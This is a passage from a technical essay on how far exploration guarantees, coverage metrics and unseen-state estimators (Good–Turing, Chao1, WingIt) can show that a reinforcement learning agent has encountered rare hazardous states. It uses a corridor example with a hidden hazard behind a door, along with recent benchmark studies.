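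The bound gives a minimum for the entropy of the true states. A maximum would matter just as much, since an auditor also wants to know how much variety the sensors failed to record. Zamboni and colleagues offer one, based on the largest singular value of the matrix that links states to observations, but it does not hold in every case. If 100 equally visited states all produce the same observation, the observation entropy is 0 and their formula gives a maximum state entropy of 2.30 nats, but the actual state entropy is 4.605 nats.

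The same thing can happen with a single hazard. If the camera image behind the corridor door is identical to the image in cell 100, the log records an ordinary visit to cell 100 each time the agent is harmed there, and the entropy of the observations is the same as if the door had never opened.

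## What exploration theory guarantees about hard-to-reach states

Visitation entropy is a poor indicator of whether an agent has entered a particular rare state. Theorists of reward-free exploration have proved the stronger result that an agent exploring in a certain way will collect data on every state that matters. The proofs depend on a definition of which states matter, and a rare hazard can easily fall outside it.

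The definition comes from the two-phase framework of Jin and colleagues. After exploring, the agent receives a reward function that gives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, so the total over an episode of $H$ steps lies between 0 and $H$. A policy is near-optimal if its expected total is within a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best possible.

No agent can gather much data about a state that it can hardly ever enter, however cleverly it acts. The framework deals with such states by setting a threshold $\delta$. A state $s$ is $\delta$-significant at step $h$ if at least one policy has a probability of $\delta$ or more of being there at that step:

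$$\max_{\pi} \Pr(s_h = s \mid \pi) \ge \delta$$

The paper illustrates this with a toy environment of five states and two actions. The agent starts in $s_0$, and its first move takes it to another state, where it stays. No action leads to $s_4$, and the action most likely to reach $s_2$ does so with probability $10^{-6}$. At $\delta = 10^{-5}$, $s_2$ is insignificant, as is the unreachable $s_4$.

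### How the algorithm covers the significant states

The exploration algorithm works on one target at a time.

1. Choose a state and a step, such as cell 40 at step 40. Pay the agent a temporary reward of 1 for being there at that step and 0 for everything else. A policy's expected reward is then its probability of hitting the target.
2. Run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on this reward for a set number of episodes, and keep every policy it used along the way.
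3. Change these policies so that they act at random on reaching the target, because the data must show what each action does there.
4. Repeat this for every combination of state and step, and put all the policies into one pool.
5. For each episode of data collection, draw a policy from the pool at random, run it and record the result.

A planner can later estimate the transition probabilities from these records and compute a policy for any reward function. Let $\mu_h(s,a)$ be the probability that an episode of data collection has the agent in state $s$ taking action $a$ at step $h$, and let $P_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ be the same probability under some other policy $\pi$. Jin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every significant state and every action satisfy

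$$\max_{\pi} \frac{P_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu_h(s,a)} \le 2SAH$$

where $S$ is the number of states and $A$ the number of actions. In other words, no policy visits a significant state more than $2SAH$ times as often as the data collection does. Each factor comes from a step of the algorithm. After enough training, the policies for a target reach it at least half as often, on average, as the best policy would, which gives the 2. A random action is the required one with probability $1/A$. Finally, there are $SH$ targets, so only one episode in $SH$ uses a policy trained for this one.

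The guarantee is useful for states that are hard to find but easy to reach once an agent knows the way. In the corridor, an agent that chooses among four actions at random is in cell 100 at step 100 with probability at most about $10^{-60}$. An agent that always moves forward is almost always there at that step, so the cell is significant and the guarantee applies to it.

Barnea, Levy and Mansour (2026) prove in *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration* that finding such states takes several rounds of learning. In their example, one of the $A$ actions at each step is correct, and any other traps the agent for good. If $m$ agents explore at the same time and then share their results, that round can uncover only about $\log_A m$ further correct actions. Finding the whole sequence in a single round would require a number of agents that grows exponentially with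 its length.

By contrast, the route to the hazard behind the corridor door is simple, but no policy gets through the door more than once in a million episodes.

### The guarantee applied to the corridor

To obtain near-optimal policies, the proof sets the threshold at

$$\delta = \frac{\varepsilon}{2SH^2}$$

The corridor has $H = 100$ steps and $S = 101$ states, counting the 100 cells and the hazard state. Suppose the agent has a camera, so that taking a picture becomes a fourth action and $A = 4$. (Adding the entrance to the list of states would change the results by only a few per cent.)

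With a tolerance of $\varepsilon = 10$, a tenth of the highest possible total reward, $\delta$ is about $5 \times 10^{-6}$. This is five times the hazard state's highest hitting probability, so the theorem does not cover that state. The theorem would hold even if the data contained no entry into it.

The hazard becomes significant once $\varepsilon$ falls to about 2. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta$ is about $5 \times 10^{-8}$ and the guarantee applies, but it is weak. The ratio $2SAH$ is 80,800, so the guaranteed rate of visiting the hazard state and taking any given action there is $10^{-6}/80{,}800$, or about $1.2 \times 10^{-11}$ per episode. Summed over all four actions, this is one visit in 20 billion episodes. An agent that always walked forward would enter the hazard state 20,000 times as often. The pool should visit it slightly more often than guaranteed, since the policies trained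 to reach cell 100 at the last step also try the door.

The number of exploration episodes is at most

$$c\left[\frac{H^5S^2A\,\iota}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{H^7S^4A\,\iota^3}{\varepsilon}\right]$$

where $c$ is an unspecified constant and $\iota$ is a logarithm. The first term pays for data collection and the second for training the pool. Leaving out $c$ and $\iota$, they come to about $4 \times 10^{16}$ and $4 \times 10^{23}$ for the corridor at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. At a million episodes per second, the training alone would take 13 billion years. The collected data would then include about two million entries into the hazard state. The theorem achieves coverage by sending the agent into harm over and over, which is tolerable only in a sandbox.

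These worst-case bounds hold for every environment of this size, including ones far more complicated than a corridor, so an algorithm may need many fewer episodes in practice. Kaufmann, Ménard and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration*, left this algorithm out of their experiments as "mostly theoretical" because its constants are unspecified. They tested their own algorithm on a chain of 31 states, where the agent starts in the middle and one move in ten goes the wrong way. Their algorithm explored the whole chain, while a random policy never reached the ends. This result is encouraging, but no state in the chain is as hard to reach as the hazard, because a policy that heads straight for one end usually gets there.

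### Why the threshold suits rewards but not harm

Ignoring insignificant states is sound for planning because of a short calculation. At any given step, there are at most $S$ such states, each with a probability below $\delta$, so the chance of being in any of them is at most $S\delta$. A planner that is completely wrong about what happens next loses at most $H$ in reward. Summed over $H$ steps, the total error is at most

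$$H \times H \times S\delta = H^2S\delta = \frac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

This bound on the ignored states' effect holds for every reward function with values between 0 and 1. In the corridor, the hazard state can change a policy's expected total reward by at most $100 \times 10^{-6} = 0.0001$, out of a possible 100.

This argument fails if a single visit can cause a loss greater than $H$. Suppose that entering the hazard state causes a loss of $L$, in the same units as the reward. The agent that always moves forward then loses $10^{-6}L$ per episode on average. If $L$ is a billion, this is 1,000, ten times the most it could earn. A smaller threshold doesn't solve the problem, because a state just below any threshold $\delta$ can still cause an average loss of almost $\delta L$, which is unbounded if $L$ is.

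Rescaling the rewards does not solve the problem either. To fit a loss of $L$ into the range from 0 to 1, a designer must divide all rewards by roughly $L$, and must shrink the tolerance $\varepsilon$ by the same factor to represent the same error in the original units. The leading term of the bound grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so a loss of a million makes that term a trillion times larger.

In fairness, the framework was built for planning, not safety. Jin and colleagues claim only that visiting the significant states is enough to find near-optimal policies. *Fast active learning for pure exploration in reinforcement learning* (Ménard, Darwiche Domingues and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent in this setting as "free to make mistakes during the learning". The threshold is also useful because some earlier methods with coverage guarantees required every state to be reachable with substantial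 probability, and ignoring the hard-to-reach states removed that requirement.

This reply supports the theorem, but it doesn't justify citing "provable coverage" as evidence of safety. Readers may be tempted to do so because *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* lists safety auditing among the uses of reward-free data. In its example, a regulator evaluates a system against several safety criteria after data collection has finished.

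The theory gives an auditor a limited way to estimate how likely a policy is to reach a hazard state, even one nobody had thought of during exploration. Jin and colleagues prove that a model estimated from the exploration data predicts the expected reward of every policy to within $\varepsilon$, for every reward function at once. The auditor could therefore define a reward of 1 for ending the episode in the hazard state and 0 otherwise. If the agent cannot leave that state, a policy's expected reward is exactly the probability that it reaches the state during the episode, so the auditor could use the model to estimate this probability for any policy.

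At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the estimate would detect a door that opens in half of all episodes, but it could not distinguish a door that opens once in a million episodes from one that never opens. That would require $\varepsilon$ below $10^{-6}$. Even the best bound published since then, which is proportional to $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$, gives about $4 \times 10^{22}$ episodes at that precision.

### What later bounds improve

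Later methods need far fewer episodes. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) attributes the original bound's poor dependence on $H$ to learning one state at a time. Kaufmann and colleagues instead maintain an upper limit on the model's error for any policy and any reward, and send the agent where that limit is largest. Ménard and colleagues improved the bound by a further factor of $H$ with an exploration bonus that falls as $1/n$ after $n$ visits, instead of the usual $1/\sqrt{n}$.

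*Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) replaces the separate training runs with a single one. The agent's temporary reward for each combination of state, action and step shrinks as the agent visits that combination more often, and the algorithm returns an average of all the policies it used. The table omits constants and logarithms, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful.

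| Result | Episodes | Corridor at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | $H^5S^2A/\varepsilon^2 + H^7S^4A/\varepsilon$ | $4 \times 10^{23}$ |
| Kaufmann and colleagues | $H^4S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ | $4 \times 10^{14}$ |
| Ménard and colleagues | $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ | $4 \times 10^{12}$ |
| Ridel and Cohen, new algorithm | $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2 + H^4S^2A/\varepsilon$ | $4 \times 10^{13}$ |
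| Ridel and Cohen, lower bound | $H^3S^2A/\varepsilon^2$ | $4 \times 10^{12}$ |

The main advance of 2026 for fully reward-free exploration is the lower bound, which shows that some environments require this many episodes from any algorithm if transition probabilities may change from step to step. The 2020 method by Ménard and colleagues was therefore already optimal, up to constants and logarithmic factors. An individual environment such as the corridor can still be much easier.

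The new algorithm helps more when the designer can name a limited set of possible reward functions in advance. In that setting, it reduces the bound for the corridor at $\varepsilon = 0.1$ from about $3 \times 10^{23}$ episodes to $4 \times 10^{13}$. An auditor who can list the hazards before exploration starts faces this easier problem.

None of this removes the threshold. Ridel and Cohen call a combination of state, action and step significant if their exploration policy itself visits it often enough, whereas the 2020 definition depends on the best policy for reaching the state. Their definition is easier for an auditor to check, by running the exploration policy and counting visits. But their theorem still lets other policies reach the insignificant combinations with a total probability of order $\varepsilon/H$. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$ this is about one in a thousand, ignoring constants,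 or a thousand times the hazard's hitting probability. The 2020 threshold is $\varepsilon/(2H)$, or one in two thousand. The allowance has stayed at this order because an event with probability $\varepsilon/H$ cannot reduce the expected reward by more than $\varepsilon$ when the total reward is at most $H$.

Barnea and colleagues keep the threshold at $\varepsilon/(2H^2S)$. When their algorithm estimates that a state is less reachable than this, it stops exploring the state and assumes that every action there leads to an artificial "sink" state. *List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar construction. The resulting model is good enough for planning, but it does not distinguish a rarely entered storeroom from a rare accident.

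The algorithm by Kaufmann and colleagues has no explicit reachability threshold. It stops once its upper bound on the error at the start of the episode is at most $\varepsilon/2$. Each state contributes to that bound roughly in proportion to the probability of reaching it, so the algorithm can stop before the agent has ever entered a hard-to-reach state.

### Guarantees that include every state

Some results do guarantee visits to every state, but under stronger assumptions. *A Provably Efficient Sample Collection Strategy for Reinforcement Learning* (Tarbouriech, Valko and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that lets an auditor specify how many samples to collect from each state. The algorithm repeatedly heads for whichever states are still short of samples. It requires that the agent can get from any state to any other in a finite expected time, and the number of steps needed to collect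 the samples depends on the longest of these times, $D$.

In a corridor without resets, an agent could walk back and forth between cells 99 and 100, try the door on every second step, and get through after about two million steps on average. The general bound for sampling every action in every state once is of order $10^{14}$ steps, which again shows how loose worst-case results can be. The bound's assumption is a greater obstacle than its looseness, because the assumption fails when harm is irreversible, as it did for stationary entropy.

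*Variance Driven Exploration* (2026) proves that its agent visits every state infinitely often under a similar assumption about finite expected travel times. This guarantee applies to an endless run, so an auditor cannot use it to bound how long a particular state will take to appear in the log.

*Robust PAC Learning of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) takes another approach for environments where several players act at once. It assumes a minimum probability of reaching each part of the environment, which lets it bound how many runs exploration needs to discover something new. To apply such a bound to the corridor, an auditor would have to set the minimum at one in a million or lower. Before the agent had ever gone through the door, the auditor would therefore need to know roughly how rarely it opens.

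## How exploration experiments count coverage

Most experimenters count visited states instead of relying on guarantees. They divide an environment into cells, record which cells the agent enters, and report the fraction entered as its coverage. This fraction depends as much on how the experimenter set up the count as on the agent.

### Four choices behind a coverage figure

Anyone who reports coverage has made four choices:

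1. which variables to track, for example a robot's position but not its speed
2. how to cut those variables into cells
3. which region to count, since the number of cells in it is the denominator
4. which runs to include

The variables and cells together form a state abstraction, a rule that groups detailed states into cells or categories for counting. If $\phi(s)$ is the cell that contains state $s$, $D$ is the set of recorded states and $C$ is the set of cells in the region, then

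$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|\{\phi(s) : s \in D\} \cap C|}{|C|}$$

Visits outside the region add nothing.

For a task in which an agent moves a cart to swing up a pole, *Multi-Horizon Future Discovery for Physics-Informed Exploration* (2026) counts cells defined by the cart's position and the pole's angle. It leaves out both speeds, so a pole balanced upright and a pole swinging quickly through the top fall into the same cell. It also reports the number of distinct cells without a denominator, so readers can tell which method entered more cells but not how many were left.

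Choosing the denominator for a coverage percentage can be difficult. Yang and colleagues point out that the documented limits of CartPole, a similar cart-and-pole benchmark, are twice as wide as the limits at which an episode ends, for both position and angle. An experimenter using the documented limits could therefore never measure more than 25% coverage. Other benchmarks include combinations of position and speed that no agent can reach. Yang and colleagues keep these in the denominator, which makes their figures conservative. Their lunar lander can fly arbitrarily high, so they had to set a maximum height.

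Angles cause a less obvious version of the problem, because programs often store an angle as its sine and cosine. On a 50-by-50 grid of those two values, the possible angles form a circle that passes through 180 of the 2,500 cells, so a pendulum that has pointed in every direction would cover only 7% of the grid.

### One log, four coverage figures

If a robot crosses a 10-by-10-metre floor in ten parallel lanes, one metre apart, and records its position every 10 cm, its log will have 1,000 positions.

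| Cells | Total | Visited | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m squares | 100 | 100 | 100% |
| 10 cm squares | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| 1 cm squares | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 m squares, with a person present or absent | 200 | 100 | 50% |

All four figures are correct. With 1 m squares, the robot has full coverage even if it never came near a 20 cm wide open drain between two lanes. Coverage of coarse cells is therefore good evidence only if everything inside a cell is about equally safe, and the auditor has to argue for that separately.

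When cells are very fine, every record falls into its own cell, so the number of visited cells is just the length of the log. Yang and colleagues had this problem when they described the lunar lander by its full state, which has six continuous variables and two binary ones. Dividing each continuous variable into 50 bins gives 15.6 billion cells, even before counting the binary variables, and every method's coverage stayed close to zero. Coarser cells would have hidden how widely the states were spread, so for this environment they used an entropy estimate based on distances instead.

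The last row of the table matters most for safety. Leaving out the person has the same effect as leaving out the battery did in the corridor, but here the unvisited half consists of the situations where the robot could run into someone. Including every variable that might matter is impractical because each one multiplies the number of cells. Ten more on-off variables would turn the 200 cells into 204,800.

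### All of training or the final policy

Many papers count every state the agent visited while it was learning. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, compared eleven methods in seven mazes this way. They ran each method for 100,000 steps without a task reward and measured the fraction of the map's units it visited, averaged over ten runs with different random seeds. Their own method had the highest coverage in every maze, from 47% in one with a bottleneck to 93% in a corridor, though it led by only one percentage point in the bottleneck maze. The other methods' coverage varied a lot with the layout. SMM, for example, covered 84% of the corridor maze but 25% of a branching one, so coverage on one map doesn't reliably predict coverage on another.

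Coverage over training can only rise, because a cell stays visited once the agent has entered it, but the current policy's coverage can fall. Training coverage is the relevant measure for a dataset or a world model, since the data from earlier policies is still available. It also proves that the visited cells are reachable, which matters if the agent will keep learning after release. The current policy's coverage, measured in new runs, is needed for an audit of a frozen policy.

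### The METRA protocol

Skill discovery research has a common procedure for measuring the current policy. In this field, one policy learns many behaviours, and a vector called a skill selects which one it carries out. METRA, a well-known method, learns a map of the environment in which distance reflects the number of steps between states. It rewards the agent for moving across this map in the direction given by the skill.

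Chang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, follow METRA's way of measuring coverage:

1. Draw 48 skills at random from the distribution used in training.
2. Run the current policy with each skill for a fixed number of steps.
3. Pool the 48 paths and mark every cell of the floor plan that they enter, using only the agent's x and y positions.
4. Divide by the number of cells in a chosen region.

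For the Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the region runs from −30 to 30 in both directions. Chang and colleagues chose these limits to avoid counting irrelevant areas, since the goals in their later tasks never take the agent further out. Their method is designed to treat walking north and walking east as the same problem. It covered more of the region than METRA, which often learned clusters of nearly identical skills.

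This is a sensible way to compare two training methods, but an auditor would have to read the result differently. An Ant lying on its back counts the same as one standing at the same position. The count also excludes positions outside the expected region, which may be the ones that matter for a safety audit. Walking out to 40 adds nothing to an Ant's coverage, so two policies can have equal coverage even though only one of them leaves the region.

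The sample of 48 skills is also small. If 1% of all skills lead to a certain cell, the sample has a 62% chance ($0.99^{48}$) of including none of them. The sample size also caps the score. With cells one unit wide, the Ant's region has 3,600 cells, and a straight walk from the centre to the edge crosses at most 59. If every skill were a straight walk, 48 of them could cover at most 79% of the region, even if the agent could reach all of it.

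### The SUN study

The most thorough recent comparison of coverage and entropy is the September 2026 study by Yang and colleagues. Their method, SUN, has the agent pick a goal $g$ from the states it has already seen and head for it. From its current state $s$, the agent picks the goal with the highest score:

$$\text{SUN}(g \mid s) = \frac{V(s,g)}{n_g}$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of earlier visits to the goal, and $V(s,g)$ is a learned estimate between 0 and 1 that is higher when the agent can reach the goal sooner and more reliably. An unreachable goal should score zero, however new it is. If $V$ drops below its starting value on the way, the agent drops the goal and picks another.

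The two main competing methods, AdaGoal and DISCOVER, train several networks to estimate reachability and treat disagreement among the networks as a sign of novelty. AdaGoal picks the goal with the most disagreement. DISCOVER adds the average estimate to the disagreement, with a weight the designer must set.

The study used 14 environments and 20 random seeds. Three were gridworlds, two of which had features that most benchmarks lack:

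- **ThreeRoom** has three rooms with no connection between them. The agent starts in the third room in only 5% of episodes, and from any room the other two are unreachable.
- **FourRoomStuck** has a room that the agent can enter but not leave. On the tiles above one entrance, half of all moves go in a random direction, so the agent can end up inside by accident.
- **GridMaze** has a narrow passage near the start that only one of nine actions gets through.

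The other environments were simulated control tasks, from pendulums to a robot arm pushing a cube. For these, Yang and colleagues divided each variable into 50 bins. The overall results exclude the full-state version of the lunar lander.

| Method | Coverage | Normalised entropy | Chance that a SUN run has higher coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN | 0.860 | 0.891 | |
| AdaGoal | 0.787 | 0.851 | 88% |
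| DISCOVER | 0.742 | 0.827 | 85% |
| Random action | 0.402 | 0.705 | 93% |

Yang and colleagues calculated these values by averaging each run's curve over all of training, then taking the mean of the middle half of all runs. A method that reaches full coverage late therefore scores lower than one that reaches it early, and SUN's 0.860 does not mean that it had left 14% of the cells unvisited by the end of training.

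In an environment with 2,500 cells, the four entropy values would correspond to an even spread over about 1,060, 780, 650 and 250 cells.

In the gridworlds, all methods eventually reached full coverage, meaning they had tried every action in every tile. The grids are small and every episode starts afresh, so even a method that explores badly gets there. The methods differed in entropy because it also depends on later visits, which were far from even. In FourRoomStuck, an agent that falls into the trap stays there for the rest of the episode, up to 200 steps, so many of its visits are to the trap.

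The environment causes some of the unevenness. Suppose the rooms in ThreeRoom are equally large and an agent spreads its visits evenly within each. Under any policy, it still spends only 5% of its time in the third room, which puts its entropy 0.24 nats below the maximum.

Coverage, like entropy, does not distinguish hazardous states from other states. Full coverage in FourRoomStuck requires the agent to enter a room with no exit and try every action there. The score would be the same if the room represented irreversible harm.

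SUN's entropy fell during training only on the pendulum, because each rare, fast state takes many common swings to reach. If that takes 60 steps, one visit to a rare state adds 59 visits to states on the way. An agent that tries harder to reach rare states therefore spreads its visits less evenly. A variant of SUN that adds reachability and novelty instead of multiplying them did best on the pendulum, because it stops aiming for rare states once the counts have grown. An auditor who ranked agents by entropy alone would therefore prefer the agent that had stopped trying to reach rare states.

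### Checkpoints for language-model agents

Grids make little sense for an agent that explores through text. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, use a list of checkpoints instead: places the agent can visit, objects it can find, and actions that work, such as opening a particular drawer. Their measure, Exploration Checkpoint Coverage, is the fraction of the $M$ checkpoints that appear in the record $\tau$ of an exploration session:

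$$\text{ECC}(\tau) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}[c_i \in \tau]$$

A program checks coverage by matching text. A room counts when the agent receives its description, and an action counts when the agent carries it out successfully.

Each model had up to 100 steps in three text environments, covering household chores, science experiments and crafting, and was told to explore freely. Qwen3-4B, a small model, then attempted tasks with and without each model's notes.

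| Explorer | Average checkpoint coverage | Change in task success, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after task training | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after task training | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, found nearly everything on the lists. The small open models found less than a third, and their notes did more harm than good. Training on tasks made exploration worse, in part because some agents stopped early. In one household session, a task-trained agent quit after one step without reaching any checkpoints, while an agent also rewarded for coverage took 49 steps and reached 87% of them.

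Checkpoint coverage has a better denominator than most grids because its lists come from the game engine, which can enumerate the states an agent can reach, so they contain no impossible cells. But Ye and colleagues then filter the checkpoints by relevance, which might remove hazards unrelated to the tasks.

The measure also counts facts one at a time. Suppose a control room has ten on/off switches, with a checkpoint for each position of each switch. An agent that turns everything on and then everything off can reach all 20 checkpoints after seeing as few as 11 of the 1,024 possible combinations. If one particular combination is dangerous, full checkpoint coverage is very little evidence that the agent has reached it.

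### Coverage without a denominator

Nobody can list all the states for an agent that writes emails or calls software tools. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing such agents, proposes five coverage measures. Three are simple fractions: the shares of available tools used, extreme input values tried, and intended language models tested. A fourth divides the number of decision paths (sequences of actions and tool calls) observed by a statistical estimate of the total.

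State coverage has no natural denominator at all. Bhardwaj describes a state by the agent's place in its workflow, its stored variables and a fingerprint of the recent conversation, and then groups these states into a finite set of abstract ones. If the tests have produced $n$ distinct abstract states, the measure is

$$C_{\text{state}} = 1 - e^{-n/\lambda}$$

where $\lambda$ is the number of states that testers expect from this type of agent, based on experience. With $\lambda = 50$, finding 50 states gives 63%, 100 gives 86% and 150 gives 95%. With $\lambda = 500$, the same 150 states give 26%.

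The formula gives less credit for each further state, as Bhardwaj intends, but reading the result as the share of possible states visited is misleading. With $\lambda = 50$, an agent that has only 50 possible states and visits them all scores 63%, while an agent that has a million and visits 150 scores 95%. An auditor can use the score to tell whether one test suite found more states than another, provided both used the same $\lambda$ and the same grouping, but has to estimate separately how many states were missed.

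### Coverage of the corridor

The corridor seems to avoid all these difficulties. Position is the obvious variable to measure and the numbered cells are the obvious list to count against, which gives the agent 100% coverage.

That calculation omits the hazard state behind the door because it is not one of the numbered cells. An auditor who adds it to the list gets 100 out of 101, or 99%, for any log in which the door stayed shut. The unvisited entry is then more useful than the percentage because it shows which state needs further investigation. But the auditor can add the hazard only after learning about the door some other way, for example from the sandbox's code.

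## Estimating how much of the state space remains unseen

A coverage figure can include only the states that someone has listed, but an auditor without a complete list can still learn something about the missing states from the agent's log. If many states appear in the log only once, the agent could probably have entered many others that it did not. Ecologists use this reasoning to estimate how many species a survey missed, and software testers have applied it to program behaviour.

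The total probability, number and potential harm of the states missing from a log can each change without the others. For example, if a builder changes what is behind the corridor door, and the agent still gets through it once in a million episodes, the number of missing states and their potential harm can change while their total probability stays the same.

| Behind the door | Chance of entry per episode | Number of unseen states | Average loss per episode |
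|---|---|---|---|
| An empty cupboard | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 0 |
| A warehouse with a million harmless rooms, one of which the agent enters at random | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| A hazard that causes a loss of a billion | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000 |

A log of 10,000 episodes has a 99% chance of being identical in all three buildings. Of the best-known estimators, Good–Turing estimates the probability of the unseen states and Chao1 estimates how many there are. Neither estimates harm, because visit counts contain no information about what the unseen states are like.

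### The Good–Turing estimate

The missing mass of a log is the total probability of the states that do not appear in it:

$$M = \sum_{s:\; n_s = 0} d(s)$$

As before, $n_s$ is the number of times state $s$ appears and $d$ is the visitation distribution. If the next visit were an independent draw from the same distribution, $M$ would be the chance that it shows a new state. I. J. Good published the standard estimate in 1953, and it also bears Alan Turing's name. It divides the number of states seen exactly once, $f_1$, by the number of visits, $N$:

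$$\hat{M} = \frac{f_1}{N}$$

Suppose a log contains ten independent visits: five to room A, three to room B, and one each to rooms C and D. Two rooms appear only once, so the estimated chance that the next visit is to a new room is 2/10, or 20%.

*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) explains the formula as a leave-one-out test, which shows how the log can provide information about rooms outside it. The test removes each of the ten visits in turn and treats it as the next visit after the other nine. The removed visit counts as a discovery if its room is absent from those nine, which is true only of the visits to C and D. The test therefore gives two discoveries in ten trials.

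In each trial, the removed visit is an independent draw from the same distribution as the rest, so the average result equals the expected missing mass of a log with nine visits. This is almost the same as that of a log with ten.

*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh, 2017) gives the accuracy of this estimate when visits are independent. The bias is at most $1/N$, and the worst-case mean squared error is about $0.61/N$. With 10,000 visits, the typical error is at most about 0.8 percentage points, and no other method could guarantee less than 0.5 points. This is precise enough to distinguish a log that misses 20% of the probability from one that misses 2%.

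Measuring rare hazards requires far more precision. The error shrinks when a log contains few rare states, but not enough. If one state appears once in 10,000 visits and none appears twice, the formula that Rajaraman and colleagues derive gives a typical error of about 0.0001, which is as large as the estimate itself and a hundred times the probability of the corridor hazard in an episode.

### Chao1 and the number of unseen states

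Estimating the number of unseen states is harder, because any amount of missing probability, however small, could be divided among arbitrarily many states. The statistician Anne Chao therefore proposed a lower bound in 1984 instead of a best guess. The version called Chao1 uses the number of distinct states in the log, $S_{\text{obs}}$, and the numbers seen exactly once and exactly twice:

$$\hat{S} = S_{\text{obs}} + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

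The second term comes from a short calculation. If a state's expected number of visits is $\lambda_s$ and visits are independent, the state has a probability of about $e^{-\lambda_s}$ of never appearing, $\lambda_s e^{-\lambda_s}$ of appearing once and $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_s^2 e^{-\lambda_s}$ of appearing twice. Summing over all states gives the expected values of $f_0$ (the number of unseen states), $f_1$ and $f_2$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

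$$\left(\sum_s \lambda_s e^{-\lambda_s}\right)^2 \le \left(\sum_s e^{-\lambda_s}\right)\left(\sum_s \lambda_s^2 e^{-\lambda_s}\right)$$

In terms of the counts, this means $f_1^2 \le 2 f_0 f_2$ on average, so the number of unseen states is at least $f_1^2/(2f_2)$. The two sides are equal only if all states are equally likely. The more the probabilities differ, the further the bound can fall below the true number.

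The October 2026 study *StateCraft* applies Chao1 to its training data, which comes from a file manager on a computer desktop. A state is a view of the file manager, such as an open folder or a dialog box. Of the 5,615 distinct states in the data, 890 appear once and 530 twice:

$$\hat{S} = 5615 + \frac{890^2}{2 \times 530} \approx 6362$$

The log would therefore contain 88.2% of the states that the process could have produced, a figure the study calls support coverage. With 586,210 recorded actions and one visit per action, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next visit shows a new state is only about 890/586,210, or 0.15%. So about 12% of the states may be missing, but they are so rare that together they account for almost none of the probability.

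The states in this log are not equally likely. If they were, each of the 6,362 would have about 92 visits, and almost certainly none would appear only once. The estimate of 6,362 is therefore a minimum, and the 88.2% is a maximum.

A second measurement in the same study, however, compared the folders the agent opened with all the folders that existed, which the experimenters knew because they had generated the filesystems themselves. Across 60 sessions, each with its own filesystem, each session's twenty runs of 300 actions together opened an average of only 9.6% of the folders. Coverage fell from 63% of the folders at the top level to about 1% of those seven levels down.

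The two percentages are compatible because one pools states from many filesystems and includes dialog boxes, while the other counts folders within each filesystem. The gap between them therefore does not measure Chao1's error, but it does illustrate the estimator's main weakness. If a folder is so deep that the runs almost never reach it, it is unlikely to appear even once, so it adds nothing to $f_1$ or $f_2$ and the estimate omits it. *StateCraft* warns that these estimates do not establish coverage of all reachable states.

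The estimates also depend on the explorer. These runs came from a script, not a trained agent. The script chose among the interface elements on the screen and got five or more levels deep in only 18.3% of the runs. The figures therefore describe what that script does in 300 actions. A trained explorer in the same filesystems could leave a very different pattern of counts, and an auditor would have to recalculate the estimates from that explorer's log.

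### Why trajectories break the estimate

Another reason for caution, given in *StateCraft*, is that visits within a run depend on one another. The leave-one-out argument requires the removed visit to be independent of the rest, but an agent's position is usually the same as, or close to, its position one step earlier.

Pananjady and colleagues show how badly this can mislead with a "sticky" chain. At each step, the agent jumps to a state drawn at random with probability $p$ and otherwise stays where it is. Suppose there are a million equally likely states, $p$ is 1%, and the log covers 10,000 steps.

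The agent makes about 100 jumps, so it visits about 101 states and leaves 99.99% of the probability unseen. The Good–Turing estimate, however, averages at most 1%, because a state can be unique in the log only if it differs from the state recorded just before it, which happens in only one step in 100. The average is actually about 0.01%, because the agent must also leave the state on the very next step, so the log contains only about one state seen once.

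The log therefore looks almost complete even when it covers very little of the state space. A robot that records its position ten times a second has the same problem, because it logs nearly every place many times in a single visit. Recording more often makes the estimate worse while adding very little information about where the robot goes.

### The windowed correction

The remedy proposed by Pananjady and colleagues, called WingIt, is to leave out a whole window of steps instead of one. For each recorded state, the method ignores all records less than $\tau$ steps away and checks whether the state appears anywhere in the remainder of the log. The estimate is the share of records whose state does not:

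$$\hat{M}_\tau = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\,s_i \ne s_j \text{ for all } j \text{ with } |i-j| \ge \tau\,\right]$$

With $\tau = 1$ this is the ordinary Good–Turing estimate. For the sticky chain above, the average result depends heavily on the window.

| Window $\tau$ | Average estimate of the missing mass |
|---|---|
| 1 step (Good–Turing) | 0.01% |
| 10 steps | 0.9% |
| 100 steps | 41% |
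| 1,000 steps | 99.98% |
| True value | 99.99% |

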